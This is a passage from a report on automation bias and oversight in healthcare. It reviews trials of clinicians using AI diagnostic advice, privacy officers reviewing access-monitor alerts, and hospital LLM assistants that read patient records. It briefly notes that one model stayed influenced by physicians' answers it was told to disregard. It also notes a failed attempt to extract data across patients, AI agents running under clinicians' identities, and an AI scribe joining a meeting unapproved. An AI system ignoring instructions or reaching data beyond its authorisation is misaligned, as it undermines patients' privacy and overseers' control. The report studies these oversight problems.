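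Earlier work shows some sign of this danger. Jackson and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2025 and found only two studies that showed clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, showing certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI conveyed high certainty. In the other, experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain, while non-experts did not.

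A stricter version, called *selective prediction*, hides a prediction entirely when it is likely to be wrong. Designers have often assumed that a clinician who sees no prediction will decide as if the AI did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, again using patients with respiratory failure, who might need antibiotics, diuretics, steroids or a combination.

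Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. Of the six patients that followed, three had at least one prediction that the team had classed as potentially harmful. Some clinicians saw these predictions, while others saw a message that the model deferred to them. The results for the affected conditions were:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
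| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when the patient did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment omitted when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but left patients just as likely to go without treatment they needed. Clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction as a hint that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed on screen that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions for which the model did give a prediction. Jabbour and colleagues warn that, for patients with respiratory failure, missing a treatment may be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one.

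The harm seemed smaller among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision support tool before. Their accuracy recovered fully when the model deferred, and they omitted needed treatment only 2 points more often than without AI, compared with 13 points for the other clinicians. However, they were older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to compare such groups reliably.

A real system would probably be worse at withholding wrong predictions. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, and they also withheld some correct ones to make the test more realistic. A hospital's software has to estimate which predictions are wrong, and any wrong ones it shows will still mislead people.

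### Letting the clinician judge first

A clinician who answers before seeing the model's answer at least starts from her own view of the case. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with its reverse. Seventy US physicians worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Some saw the model's analysis first, while others gave their own answers first. The model could then combine its analysis with the physician's, point out disagreements and criticise each proposed diagnosis.

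| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | – |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |

The difference in overall scores between the two orders was small enough to be due to chance. But the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. Jackson and colleagues found just one study that compared the order in which advice was shown, and its results also favoured showing the AI's advice first.

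Judging first took 57 seconds longer per case, though this too could be due to chance. When the team excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, an extra 92 seconds per case would add about half an hour.

These results leave open whether judging first protects against wrong advice, because no errors were planted in the model's output. The model was usually better than the physicians, so anything that moved them closer to its answers would raise their average score. The results might differ with a model that was often wrong.

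The physician-first group gives some idea of the harm, because the researchers had each physician's answers from before and after consulting the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so part of the improvement may come from taking a second look at the case. A hospital that records its staff's first answers could make the same comparison and see when advice makes their answers worse.

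Criticism from the model is also less independent than it seems. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's own analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of physician-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. The model was instructed to disregard the physician's answers, but those answers still appeared to influence it. A safer design would have the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answers. The system would also need to check that the criticism appears, because the model left out the joint analysis in 10% of physician-first cases.

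An earlier trial used the same cases and found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their collaborative design. They may be right, but only 8% of their participants were first-time users of generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, and nobody randomly assigned physicians to the ordinary or the collaborative version.

In the Spanish simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, where the assistant gave advice during live conversations, consultations with it took 10.7% longer, or about 35 seconds. The extra time seemed worthwhile on difficult cases. But on the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did better without the assistant, by about 8 percentage points in an exploratory analysis. If that result holds up, a clinic could save time and avoid some errors by offering the assistant only for cases the doctor finds hard.

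### Training and experience

In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points even though they had all taken 20 hours of AI training. Because every participant took the course, the trial can't show whether scores would have fallen further without it. A second trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also recruited only physicians with AI training, 60 in all. It randomized access to a model, so it could test whether trained physicians benefit from having one, but not what the training contributed.

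To measure the effect of a course, researchers would have to assign some physicians to take it and others to wait, then give both groups the same mixture of correct and wrong advice. They would need both kinds because a course that mostly taught physicians to distrust the model could lead them to accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice. A course of 20 hours per person also takes a lot of time, adding up to 1,000 hours for a department of 50 physicians.

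The evidence on shorter lessons and general knowledge of AI is discouraging. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, educational interventions did not change clinicians' trust in AI, and knowing more about AI either did not affect their decisions or worsened them. Clinical experience looks more useful. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathology experts relied less on the model, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Experts who were more confident while using the model relied on it more, so a clinician who feels sure after reading the advice may only be repeating it.

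Practice with feedback might work better than a lecture. Clinicians could work through cases with known answers, then see how often they had accepted the model's errors and rejected its correct advice. Gaube and colleagues similarly suggest giving new users a set of test cases that shows where a system is strong and weak. None of the 45 studies in the 2026 review examined the effect of giving clinicians feedback on their performance.

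## Do privacy staff and other administrators over-rely on models too?

No published study appears to have compared privacy officers' verdicts with and without a model's score. The closest evidence comes from other desk jobs in which people see a score before deciding, such as setting bail, screening reports of child abuse and admitting students. Professionals in those jobs have often followed scores less closely than laboratory experiments suggest. Access review differs from all of these jobs, mostly in ways that should make officers more likely to dismiss a correct alert than to confirm a false one.

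### Software built for an analyst

The nearest work on access review itself comes from Liverpool John Moores University. *A Hybrid Density-Based Outlier Detection Model for Privacy*, by Boddy, Hurst and colleagues, describes a system that picks unusual accesses out of a hospital's log and shows them to an analyst. For each log entry, the system scores the user, patient, device and combination of screens opened by how far each differs from its nearest neighbours in the data. A score near 1 is ordinary, and the system flags an entry if its four scores average more than 2. In 18 months of logs from a specialist hospital in Liverpool, it flagged 145 of 1,007,727 entries, or about eight a month.

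An analyst could check eight entries a month, but she might assume that anything on such a short list must be serious. The top entry averaged 4.1. Its user, patient and device each scored between 1.05 and 1.09, and only the combination of screens stood out, at 13.3. If the analyst hovers over this entry on the system's chart, she sees the time and the average score, so she could easily come to suspect the user, whom the software had rated as ordinary.

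Boddy and colleagues expect the analyst to judge intent, which the score does not measure, and they use the analyst's verdicts to retrain the model. They left testing with hospital analysts to future work, so their results don't show whether analysts would judge intent themselves or simply agree with the score.

Later work by some of the same researchers did include human confirmation. In *Securing electronic health records against insider threats*, an outlier detector marked anomalies in a UK hospital's data, and the researchers then confirmed them in conversation. Because the confirmation came after the software had marked the anomalies, it was not an independent check.

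The paper gives a positive predictive value of 45% for the model it recommends, with 48 correct out of 107. But the total is 107 for all three models tested, so it is more likely to be the number of labelled anomalies, which would mean the recommended model missed 59 of them. Reviewers would then have to watch for missing alerts, rather than the false alarms that a positive predictive value of 45% implies.

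Some commercial software makes part of the decision itself by learning from past alerts which new ones to dismiss. According to Imprivata's *3 Ways Stony Brook Medicine Transformed its Privacy Program Using AI*, the hospital's privacy team used such software to halve its alerts in a year "without missing any high-risk access". This is a vendor's claim, and the team could check the claim about missed accesses only by sampling the dismissed alerts. If it never does, it relies completely on the software for those alerts.

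### Predicting what defendants will do

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would commit a crime or miss their court date if released before trial. Each participant read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated each one's risk from 0% to 100%. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a model's prediction. Courts had released all the defendants, so the researchers knew what each had gone on to do.

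| | Harmless defendants rated as likely offenders | Average accuracy score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 17.7% | 0.756 |
| People with the model | 14.8% | 0.786 |
| Model alone | 10.1% | 0.807 |

On average, participants who saw the model's prediction moved 61% of the way towards it from the estimate of the group that did not see it. They gave the prediction more weight than their own judgement, but would have done better by giving it even more. Only 24% of them beat the model, and the few who reported following it completely scored highest.

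Participants could not tell how accurate the model was, which left them little protection against a bad one. Its accuracy varied from one set of 25 defendants to another, but their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to these differences. Those who felt more confident in their own predictions also tended to do worse.

They also moved further towards the model's prediction for Black defendants (68% of the way) than for white defendants (54%) when it predicted a higher risk than people did unaided. In experiments on predictions of teachers' performance, participants showed no general automation bias, but they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. A privacy officer might likewise find a false alert more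 convincing if it names an agency nurse rather than a senior consultant.

### What professionals do with a score

Online participants paid a few dollars are a poor substitute for judges. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. The assessment recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but Green and Chen recount that the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its earlier level. In a field experiment reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues gave a judge the risk score in randomly selected cases and found little overall effect on decisions, though they studied only one judge.

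The largest of these experiments took place in a university admissions office. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models that predicted applicants' chances of admission about equally well overall but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 real applications, admissions officers saw one of the two models' scores, chosen at random. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

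The experiment can't show whether the officers weighed the score sensibly against essays and references or barely looked at it. It also can't show whether they resisted wrong scores, because there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit. The score was also only a rough signal to help officers allocate their attention, whereas an access alert is closer to an accusation.

In a child protection trial, professionals used a risk score without simply following it. Teams of about five social workers in a Colorado county decide each weekday which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 children there and randomly chose the households for which the team could see a score. The score ranged from 1 to 20 and predicted the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years.

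Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. They investigated about the same share of children as teams without the score, and no more of those with high scores. But they seem to have chosen better which children to investigate, because children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. The reduction in a broader measure of harm was only just statistically significant.

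The social workers knew about the new allegation, which the model's score ignored. The score depended mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. Before the trial, the social workers had also practised on examples that showed why they should not decide by the score alone. For instance, a child with no history might get a low score even though a clear allegation of sexual abuse legally required an investigation. Privacy officers who phone the ward can similarly get information that an access monitor lacks. It would be reasonable to train them on cases where the score is misleading, although the trial did not test the training separately.

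Grimon and Mills did not plant errors, so their trial does not show how often teams followed a wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) examined real errors in another child-welfare service. Workers there were less likely to follow the recommendation when the risk score on their screen was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Other evidence is less reassuring. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when recommendations were least accurate. They also describe Albright's research on Kentucky judges, who overrode the recommended default to impose harsher bond conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that oversight is good, since reviewers may be overriding the wrong cases.

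### Would privacy officers accept alerts or dismiss them?

The rarity of violations should push officers towards dismissing alerts. In the earlier invented example, fewer than one alert in 100 was a real violation, so an officer who closed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time. Clinicians in most of the diagnosis experiments had reason to trust the advice because they saw more good advice than bad, whereas an officer sees mostly false alerts and has reason to distrust them. She also learns to trust the absence of an alert, because only two of the roughly 190,000 accesses that the monitor leaves unflagged each day are violations.

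She will also hear about her false accusations more often than the snooping she misses. When she wrongly confirms an alert, the employee will probably object, perhaps using the rota as evidence, but she may never find out that she wrongly closed one unless the patient complains. Over the years, she will remember several false accusations and hardly any missed snoopers, which should make her even more inclined to dismiss alerts.

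Unlike a radiologist reading an X-ray, a privacy officer can ask the employee for an explanation. A nurse who was covering for a sick colleague can give the officer evidence that the software lacked, which should clear many innocent staff who were flagged by mistake. But a snooper can give the same excuse, and will get away with it if the officer doesn't check the rota. Employees' explanations therefore also make officers more likely to dismiss alerts, unless a very high score has already convinced the officer that the employee is lying.

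Alerts wait in a queue, so a privacy officer can usually investigate before deciding, whereas a doctor may have to treat a patient at once. This should reduce mistakes in both directions and is the best reason to expect privacy officers to do better than clinicians. A long backlog removes this advantage. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance on decision aids. Closing an alert is quicker than confirming it, which leads to interviews and a disciplinary process. A rushed officer would therefore probably accept the software's low scores too readily, and might dismiss some high ones as well.

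Confirming an alert can also lead to a colleague losing their job. A study of Taiwan's national health insurer offers some evidence of how much such consequences matter to reviewers, although no AI was involved. The insurer pays doctors to review claims and deduct the cost of unnecessary treatment. Its reviewers were anonymous until October 2016, when it began telling hospitals the names of some reviewers who made deductions. In *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions*, Wang, Chien and colleagues (2022) gave 1,457 claims that anonymous reviewers had already judged to reviewers who had to sign their decisions. Senior doctors then assessed both sets of decisions for 695 of the claims.

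| | Anonymous reviewers | Named reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a deduction | 33.6% | 13.7% |
| Decisions assessed as too harsh | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| Decisions assessed as too lenient | 4.0% | 12.8% |
| All inappropriate decisions | 15.1% | 15.4% |

Named reviewers made about as many mistakes as anonymous ones, but most of their mistakes favoured the hospital. An insurer that tracked only the overall error rate would have seen almost no change. Naming the reviewers may not explain the whole shift, because the named reviewers were volunteers from six specialties and the new policy also required a second reviewer to agree to any deduction. Wang and colleagues counted only the first reviewer's decision, but that reviewer may have decided differently knowing that a second would follow.

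A ward manager who reviews alerts about her own staff probably feels more pressure to be lenient than a privacy officer at a large hospital, who may never have met the nurse she investigates. The manager has to work with her staff afterwards and find someone to cover the shifts of anyone she reports.

Pressure from outside the ward pushes the other way. After the ICO's letters to health leaders in November, a UK privacy officer has more reason to worry about missing a snooper. If she closes a high-scoring alert and the patient later proves a violation, the log will contain the software's warning. She may therefore confirm high-scoring alerts on weak evidence and close ordinary ones too quickly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites a study in which having to answer to others reduced automation bias, but the Taiwanese results suggest that the effect depends heavily on whom the reviewer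 answers to.

For ordinary alerts, then, the greater danger is probably that reviewers will wrongly dismiss them. Reviewers become more likely to wrongly confirm an alert when the software marks it as exceptionally serious. A reviewer who decides requests *before* the record opens is under a different pressure, because a doctor is waiting for the answer. She will probably lean towards granting access, even when the software recommends refusing it.

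### An experiment a hospital could run

A hospital could test these predictions by putting invented cases with known answers into its privacy officers' queue. It could model the proper accesses on closed cases in which the supervisor confirmed the reason and the rota was consistent with it, and the violations on cases in which the employee admitted snooping. Admitted cases are likely to be easier to detect, so some violations should instead be modelled on cases that the monitor missed and that came to light through patients' complaints. The officers would know that the queue contained test cases but not which ones they were. If an officer phoned the ward about a test case, a researcher would have to play the manager, and the case would end before it reached human resources.

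For each case, a computer would decide at random whether the officer saw the software's score, and some of the scores would be wrong. All cases about the same invented employee should stay in the same group, because an officer who has seen a high score for someone may remember it the next time. As a similar precaution, Grimon and Mills kept each household in its original group when a new report came in.

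The hospital would then count both kinds of error. In these invented results, each figure is the number of wrong verdicts out of 50 cases:

| Test case | Software's score | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper access | Low (right) | 10 | 4 |
| Proper access | High (wrong) | 10 | 18 |
| Violation | High (right) | 15 | 7 |
| Violation | Low (wrong) | 15 | 27 |

When the score was wrong, showing it increased false accusations by 16 percentage points and missed violations by 24. When it was right, showing it reduced them by 12 and 16 points. Whether the hospital should show the score depends on how often it is right. For violations, the two effects would cancel out if the software scored 60% of them correctly:

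0.6 × 16 points = 0.4 × 24 points

Below 60%, showing the score would cause officers to miss more violations than hiding it.

The hospital should also record how long each case took and whether the officer phoned the ward. If officers call less often when they see a low score, that would help explain the missed violations, and the hospital could, for example, require a call for a random share of low-scoring alerts.

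Even 400 test cases would give only rough answers. With 50 cases in each group, chance could plausibly produce a gap of 16 points, though probably not one of 24. The test cases could also distort the results by making violations too common. If officers check 50 alerts a day, the earlier example implies that they see about one real violation every two days. Adding two invented violations a day would make violations about five times as common, which might make officers more suspicious. Adding one a week would affect their habits much less, but a single hospital would then need almost four years to use all 200 violations, whereas twenty hospitals could use them in ten weeks.

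Planted complaints could test whether privacy officers trust the absence of an alert too much. Suppose an invented patient writes that his ex-wife, a clerk at the hospital, seems to know about his diagnosis. In the scenario, she has read his record, but the monitoring software found nothing unusual in her accesses. Some officers would see that result, and others would see no result from the software. If the officers who saw it were more likely to close the complaint without investigating, the software's error would have led some of them to miss a violation.

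Real alerts need a different method, because a hospital can't ethically show an officer a score it knows to be wrong when an employee's job is at stake. If the hospital has two monitors of similar accuracy, it could randomly choose which one's score the officer sees, as Lee and colleagues did with applicants. If officers confirmed an alert more often when they saw the higher of the two scores, the hospital would know that the outcome for an employee depended partly on which software it used, though it still wouldn't know which verdicts were correct.

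## What changes when an AI system opens the records itself?

Hospitals have begun building language models into their record systems, so a doctor can type a question about a patient and get an answer drawn from the notes and test results. The doctor makes one access decision by opening the chart, and the software then reads far more of it than she would. Most of the evidence concerns two such assistants, Duke Health's Scout and Stanford's ChatEHR. It comes from real hospital records, so it applies more directly to record access than the experiments on diagnosis do. But the teams that built the assistants collected this evidence, and they measured use, speed and accuracy rather than improper access.

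### From question to answer

Suppose a doctor asks Scout whether a drug has affected a patient's kidneys. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, describes how a main language model, called the orchestrator, plans the search. The orchestrator might look up the dates of the drug orders, then search for blood results from the same period. It gives parts of the work to subagents, which are separate model runs that pick out relevant results, medications or passages from notes. Scout cites a source for each claim in its answer, and clicking a citation opens an "evidence card" with the source passage.

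ChatEHR leaves less of the data selection to the model. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that the user chooses the types of data and the time range, and the system loads all the matching data for the model to process. If the record is too long, the system splits it into parts, runs the model on them in parallel and combines the results.

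Both assistants depend on the clinician's own permissions. ChatEHR's chat window uses the user's credentials and is set to the patient whose chart is open, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025). Scout's early standalone version relied on Duke's Epic system to decide which patients a user could see, and did not check access itself. Security reviewers raised this in early 2026, and the developers resolved it before the wider launch, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers also tried to extract one patient's data while working in another's chart, but failed.

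The assistant uses its user's permissions, so it can't open records that the user can't, but in most hospitals the user can open almost every patient's record. A clinician who looks up a neighbour can now get a summary of years of notes in about 40 seconds, Scout's median response time.

### How much of the record one question touches

Developers measure what a model processes in *tokens*, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Scout's heaviest users, the top fifth by tasks per active day, used a median of 630,000 tokens per task, compared with 390,000 for everyone else. ChatEHR's first 23,000 sessions used 19 billion tokens, an average of about 830,000 each. ChatEHR can handle records of up to 20 million tokens.

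The 390,000 tokens would come to about 290,000 words if they were all ordinary prose. In Duke's trial, people working without Scout took about ten minutes per task, long enough to read perhaps 2,500 words. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the tokens also include codes, instructions and passages that Scout processes more than once. But even if only a tenth of the tokens were distinct text from the record, Scout would have processed more than ten times as much text as a person could read in that time.

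ChatEHR loads its data before the model starts searching, whereas a nurse looking for an allergy stops when she finds it. A third of ChatEHR sessions used every available type of data, and over half used records from outside organisations.

Software reading a record does less harm than a colleague reading it, provided the text goes no further. Duke's agreement with Microsoft, which hosts the model, prohibits keeping the data, according to DIHI's *Playbook Appendix of Tools*, a guide from the Duke institute that runs Scout. The summary is probably the greater risk, because a doctor who asks for a patient's history before treating a sprained wrist may learn of a psychiatric admission she would never have looked for.

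Duke narrowed what Scout reads, mainly to save money. The median search of the whole record cost $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a search of the last 30 days. In May 2026 nearly a third of tasks used the "all-time" option. By July the team had replaced it with a two-year window, though users can still enter earlier dates by hand.

### Whose name goes in the log?

Duke logs each Scout task with its user, patient, prompt, response and citations. ChatEHR's logs contain the questions and answers, and the data types and period the user selected. A privacy officer could see from ChatEHR's log how much data the user asked to load. She could see from Scout's citations which notes supported the answer, but not which other notes the software read and didn't cite.

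The prompt gives the reviewer evidence of why a record was opened, which an ordinary audit log doesn't include. When Yeh and colleagues had a language model classify Scout's prompts, it put 92.5% of tasks under direct clinical care and could not infer a purpose for 3.1%. But either a patient's doctor or a neighbour could type "summarize this patient's history", so the wording can't establish that the user had a legitimate reason to see the chart.

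The hospital's main audit log also has to attribute the access to someone, and the choice affects what an access monitor can detect:

- **The clinician alone.** Rules about surnames and addresses still work. But the log may show her opening dozens of notes from different years within seconds, and software trained on human behaviour could flag that as suspicious. After enough such false alarms, reviewers may start closing alerts about heavy reading unread, including those about people.
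- **The program alone.** A program has no surname, address or ex-husband, so the rules about personal connections find nothing. A snooper who used it would leave no trace under her own name.
- **Both, with a task number.** The monitor can check the clinician for personal connections and compare the program's reading with that of other programs.

The third option is the best, but a hospital would still have to retrain and test its monitor. The Boston and Vanderbilt logs predate such assistants, so results based on them may not hold when both people and programs open records. Retraining on a log that doesn't separate the two could make the monitor worse, because it would learn to treat very heavy reading as normal for people.

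Attribution is harder when no clinician has asked a question. According to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, the Stanford team's own page, 60% of the system's usage comes from connections that run fixed prompts over sets of patients. One such connection screens 600 charts to find 10 to 40 patients who may be eligible for hospice care. In the Boston data, opening more than 200 records a day was part of a warning sign. A monitor that applied such a threshold to the hospice program would flag it every day, and staff would be tempted to exempt it altogether.

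Many hospitals may be using clinicians' identities for such work. In a survey of 250 US health care leaders for Imprivata, 35% said their AI agents ran under a clinician's delegated identity, 16% said they used only separate service accounts, and 46% reported a mixture. Leaders at 72% of the organisations said that staff at least occasionally deployed AI tools without formal IT approval.

These figures come from Imprivata, which sells identity and access software. Brinsa (2026), in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, points out that the published method omits how participants were recruited and how many responded. Only 28% of the organisations had agents in routine use, so some of the answers about identity may describe pilots or plans. The survey is reasonable evidence that agents run under clinicians' names, but it is not a reliable measure of how often this happens.

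### Scout in daily use

On July 9, 2026, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts belonging to physicians, residents, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other practitioners, such as dentists. The expansion did not include registered nurses, although 148 had used Scout in earlier trials. Eligible practitioners first had to complete an online course that took about 11 minutes. By August 6, about a third had completed it, and 78% of those had used Scout.

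From September 2025 to early August 2026, 2,635 people completed 80,465 tasks on 37,002 patients' records. Stanford launched ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and other practitioners in September 2025, with a training video that stressed checking the output. By July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions.

Checking an AI system's answers takes less time than searching the records by hand. In Duke's randomized trial, 20 participants each worked through ten patients' cases, half with Scout and half without. Scout cut the average time from 9.7 minutes to 6.0, including the checking participants felt they needed. Senior physicians who didn't know which answers came from Scout rated Scout's answers about as accurate as the others and more complete. But participants were slightly less sure of their performance with Scout, perhaps because they had not found the information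 themselves.

Duke also used a second model to compare Scout's claims with the chart. The model flagged 17 of 187 claims about five patients as unsupported. A manual review found that 11 of the 17 were supported, so the model's positive predictive value was only 35%, but it missed no errors in that small sample. A similar automated check at Stanford found 2.33 unsupported claims per ChatEHR summary, some of which may also be false alarms.

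None of these checks tests whether the access was proper. A citation can show that a diagnosis is in the record, but not that the user needed to know it. Citations also help only users who open them. ChatEHR did not yet have automatic citations when Shah and colleagues wrote their report. They warn that users may check the output less as they get used to it, and suggest monitoring how often users open the source documents, which would be a practical measure of automation bias.

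### How a use becomes approved at Duke

Any Scout user can save a prompt for reuse as a *SmartTask*. The evidence Duke requires grows with the number of people who use it:

| Users | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval; the user checks every answer |
| About 1–5 | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least 5 patients |
| About 6–20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, also covering safety, and teaching material; results go to the institute |
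| Everyone eligible | Approval by the health system, with continuing automated checks |

According to the institute's playbook, a single run that could cause serious harm should halt a task's expansion until staff understand and fix the cause. This process helped in April 2026, when clinicians evaluating a discharge summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread written doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only people who knew the conventions of such notes could spot the error. The team told the model to copy medication details word for word and later applied the rule to all of Scout.

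The early steps are easy to pass by luck. A team that tests five patients needs five successes, because four would be only 80%. A task that fails for one patient in five would still pass about a third of the time. Even 30 runs would have about a three-in-four chance of missing an error that affects one patient in 100. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

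Only two of the 752 SmartTasks had completed approval for the whole health system by August 2026, and SmartTasks made up 19% of all Scout tasks. For the other Scout tasks, and for SmartTasks with a single user, the clinician who asked is the only person who has to check the answer. The criteria in the table apply to the answer, not to how much of the record the software read to produce it. The playbook includes a request that people who propose a task "right-size" the data it needs, but this is part of a survey on costs and benefits.

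### The note-taker at the hepatology meeting

Duke and Stanford decided to let software read their records, but an Ontario hospital never decided to allow the program that recorded its liver specialists on September 23, 2024. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes the incident based on what the hospital reported.

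A physician left a hospital in June 2023, but the organiser of its regular online rounds never removed him from the invitation list. He had used his personal email address for the invitation, against hospital policy. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, a transcription tool, on his own device. The tool found the meeting link in his calendar, joined without notice and recorded a discussion of seven patients, including their names, diagnoses and treatment. It then emailed the participants a summary and access to the transcript.

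Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not reply. The commissioner's office said the hospital should have made the request itself.

Nobody decided whether the AI agent, or the former colleague who owned it, should hear about these seven patients. The organiser had invited the doctor to the rounds while he still worked there, and the doctor later connected an app to his calendar. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* notes that the doctor had stopped attending the rounds, but his AI agent attended.

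The tool never opened a health record, so the case is only partly comparable to Scout. The physician could have clicked the old link himself, but he would have had to choose to, and colleagues might have recognised him. No access monitor could have caught the tool, because the discussion left no entry in the audit log. The hospital found out only because the tool emailed everyone.

### Approve each retrieval, approve each task, or audit later?

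A hospital can check an assistant's access to records by having the clinician approve each item before the assistant retrieves it, having experts approve a type of task before others reuse it, or having reviewers check a selection of completed tasks. The table estimates the work for Scout's 80,465 tasks, using invented figures of 20 retrievals per task, ten seconds to approve each retrieval, and ten minutes to evaluate a completed task.

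| Check | Work | Can catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each retrieval | 4,470 hours | A wrong patient or an unneeded sensitive note, before the software reads it | Snooping by the person who gives the approval |
| Each of 752 saved tasks, 30 runs each | 3,760 hours, mostly once | Repeated errors and tasks that read too much | A sound task run on a neighbour's record; all unsaved prompts |
| A random 1% of completed tasks | 134 hours | Snooping, wrong patients and excessive reading, after the event | Most individual violations |

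Approving every retrieval would take more than three minutes per task, nearly all the time Scout saved in the trial. Clinicians who had to click 20 times per question would also soon stop reading the prompts if they respond to them as they do to repeated drug alerts. Requiring approval makes more sense for a few sensitive categories, such as psychiatric notes, where prompts would be rare enough for clinicians to notice.

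Approving a task is more worthwhile when many people reuse the same prompt. Checking thirty runs would take five hours, and the result would apply to every later use until the task or the model changed. Duke doesn't spend that much time on all 752 tasks, and shouldn't, since a task with one user may not last. But the approval covers only what the software does, so someone still has to check who ran it and on whose record.

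Only the later audit can do that for every kind of prompt, and random selection alone would be too weak. If one task in 1,000 were improper, about 80 of Scout's 80,465 tasks would be, and a 1% sample would probably find one or none. Reviewers could find more by also checking tasks where the user has a personal connection to the patient, or where a narrow question came with a very wide time range.

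Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose a similar division of labour for checking the quality of medical AI, in which automated tools screen everything and people review the flagged cases. They consider it infeasible to monitor every measure by hand. Such screening can produce more false alarms than real ones, as Duke's automated judge did, so the hospital would have to allow for those too.

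None of the three checks would have caught the Ontario tool, because the hospital had neither approved it nor logged its activity. The commissioner's office recommended a virtual lobby, where the host must admit each participant manually. The host then approves each access, which is practical here because there are a few dozen participants to check rather than thousands of retrievals. This works only if the host reads the names and turns away any participant she can't account for.

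## What does the law require of the human reviewer and the institution?

US, EU and UK law all require hospitals to protect health records from improper access, but none sets a minimum time for checking an alert. The main difference is that US privacy rules protect the patient whose record was opened, while EU and UK data protection law also protects the employee flagged by the software, because it limits important decisions made without real human involvement. No published ruling appears to apply these laws to software that monitors access to records, so their effect on hospitals has to be interpreted, with some guidance from cases about other scores, such as credit ratings.

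### Regular review in the United States

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main US law on the privacy of health records. Its Security Rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2003), requires hospitals to have hardware, software or procedures that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain patient data. Hospitals must also have procedures for regularly reviewing audit logs and access reports.

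The rule doesn't define "regularly" or specify what share of alerts staff must check or how thoroughly. When choosing security measures, hospitals must take account of their size, their technical capabilities, the cost, and how likely and serious the risks are. A large hospital with no review would clearly break the rule, but a team that checks 50 of 1,938 alerts a day can't tell from the rule whether that is enough.

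The Security Rule doesn't mention AI, but part of it already covers software that opens records. Hospitals must limit access to "persons or software programs" that have access rights, so they need to authorise an AI assistant's access as well as a clinician's. They must also give each user a unique name or number. Letting a program work under a clinician's login arguably defeats the purpose of that requirement.

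Under eCFR's *Administrative requirements*, hospitals must punish staff who break the privacy rules and keep a record of any punishment for six years. Hospitals choose the punishment. HHS, the US health department, explains in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) that penalties can range from a warning to dismissal, depending on how serious the violation was, whether it was intentional and whether it was part of a pattern. Reviewers can face sanctions too, since HHS notes that a sanctions policy can cover failure to investigate a potential security incident. HIPAA gives an accused employee no right to have a person decide the case, although employment law or a union contract may.

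### When an unread alert starts the clock

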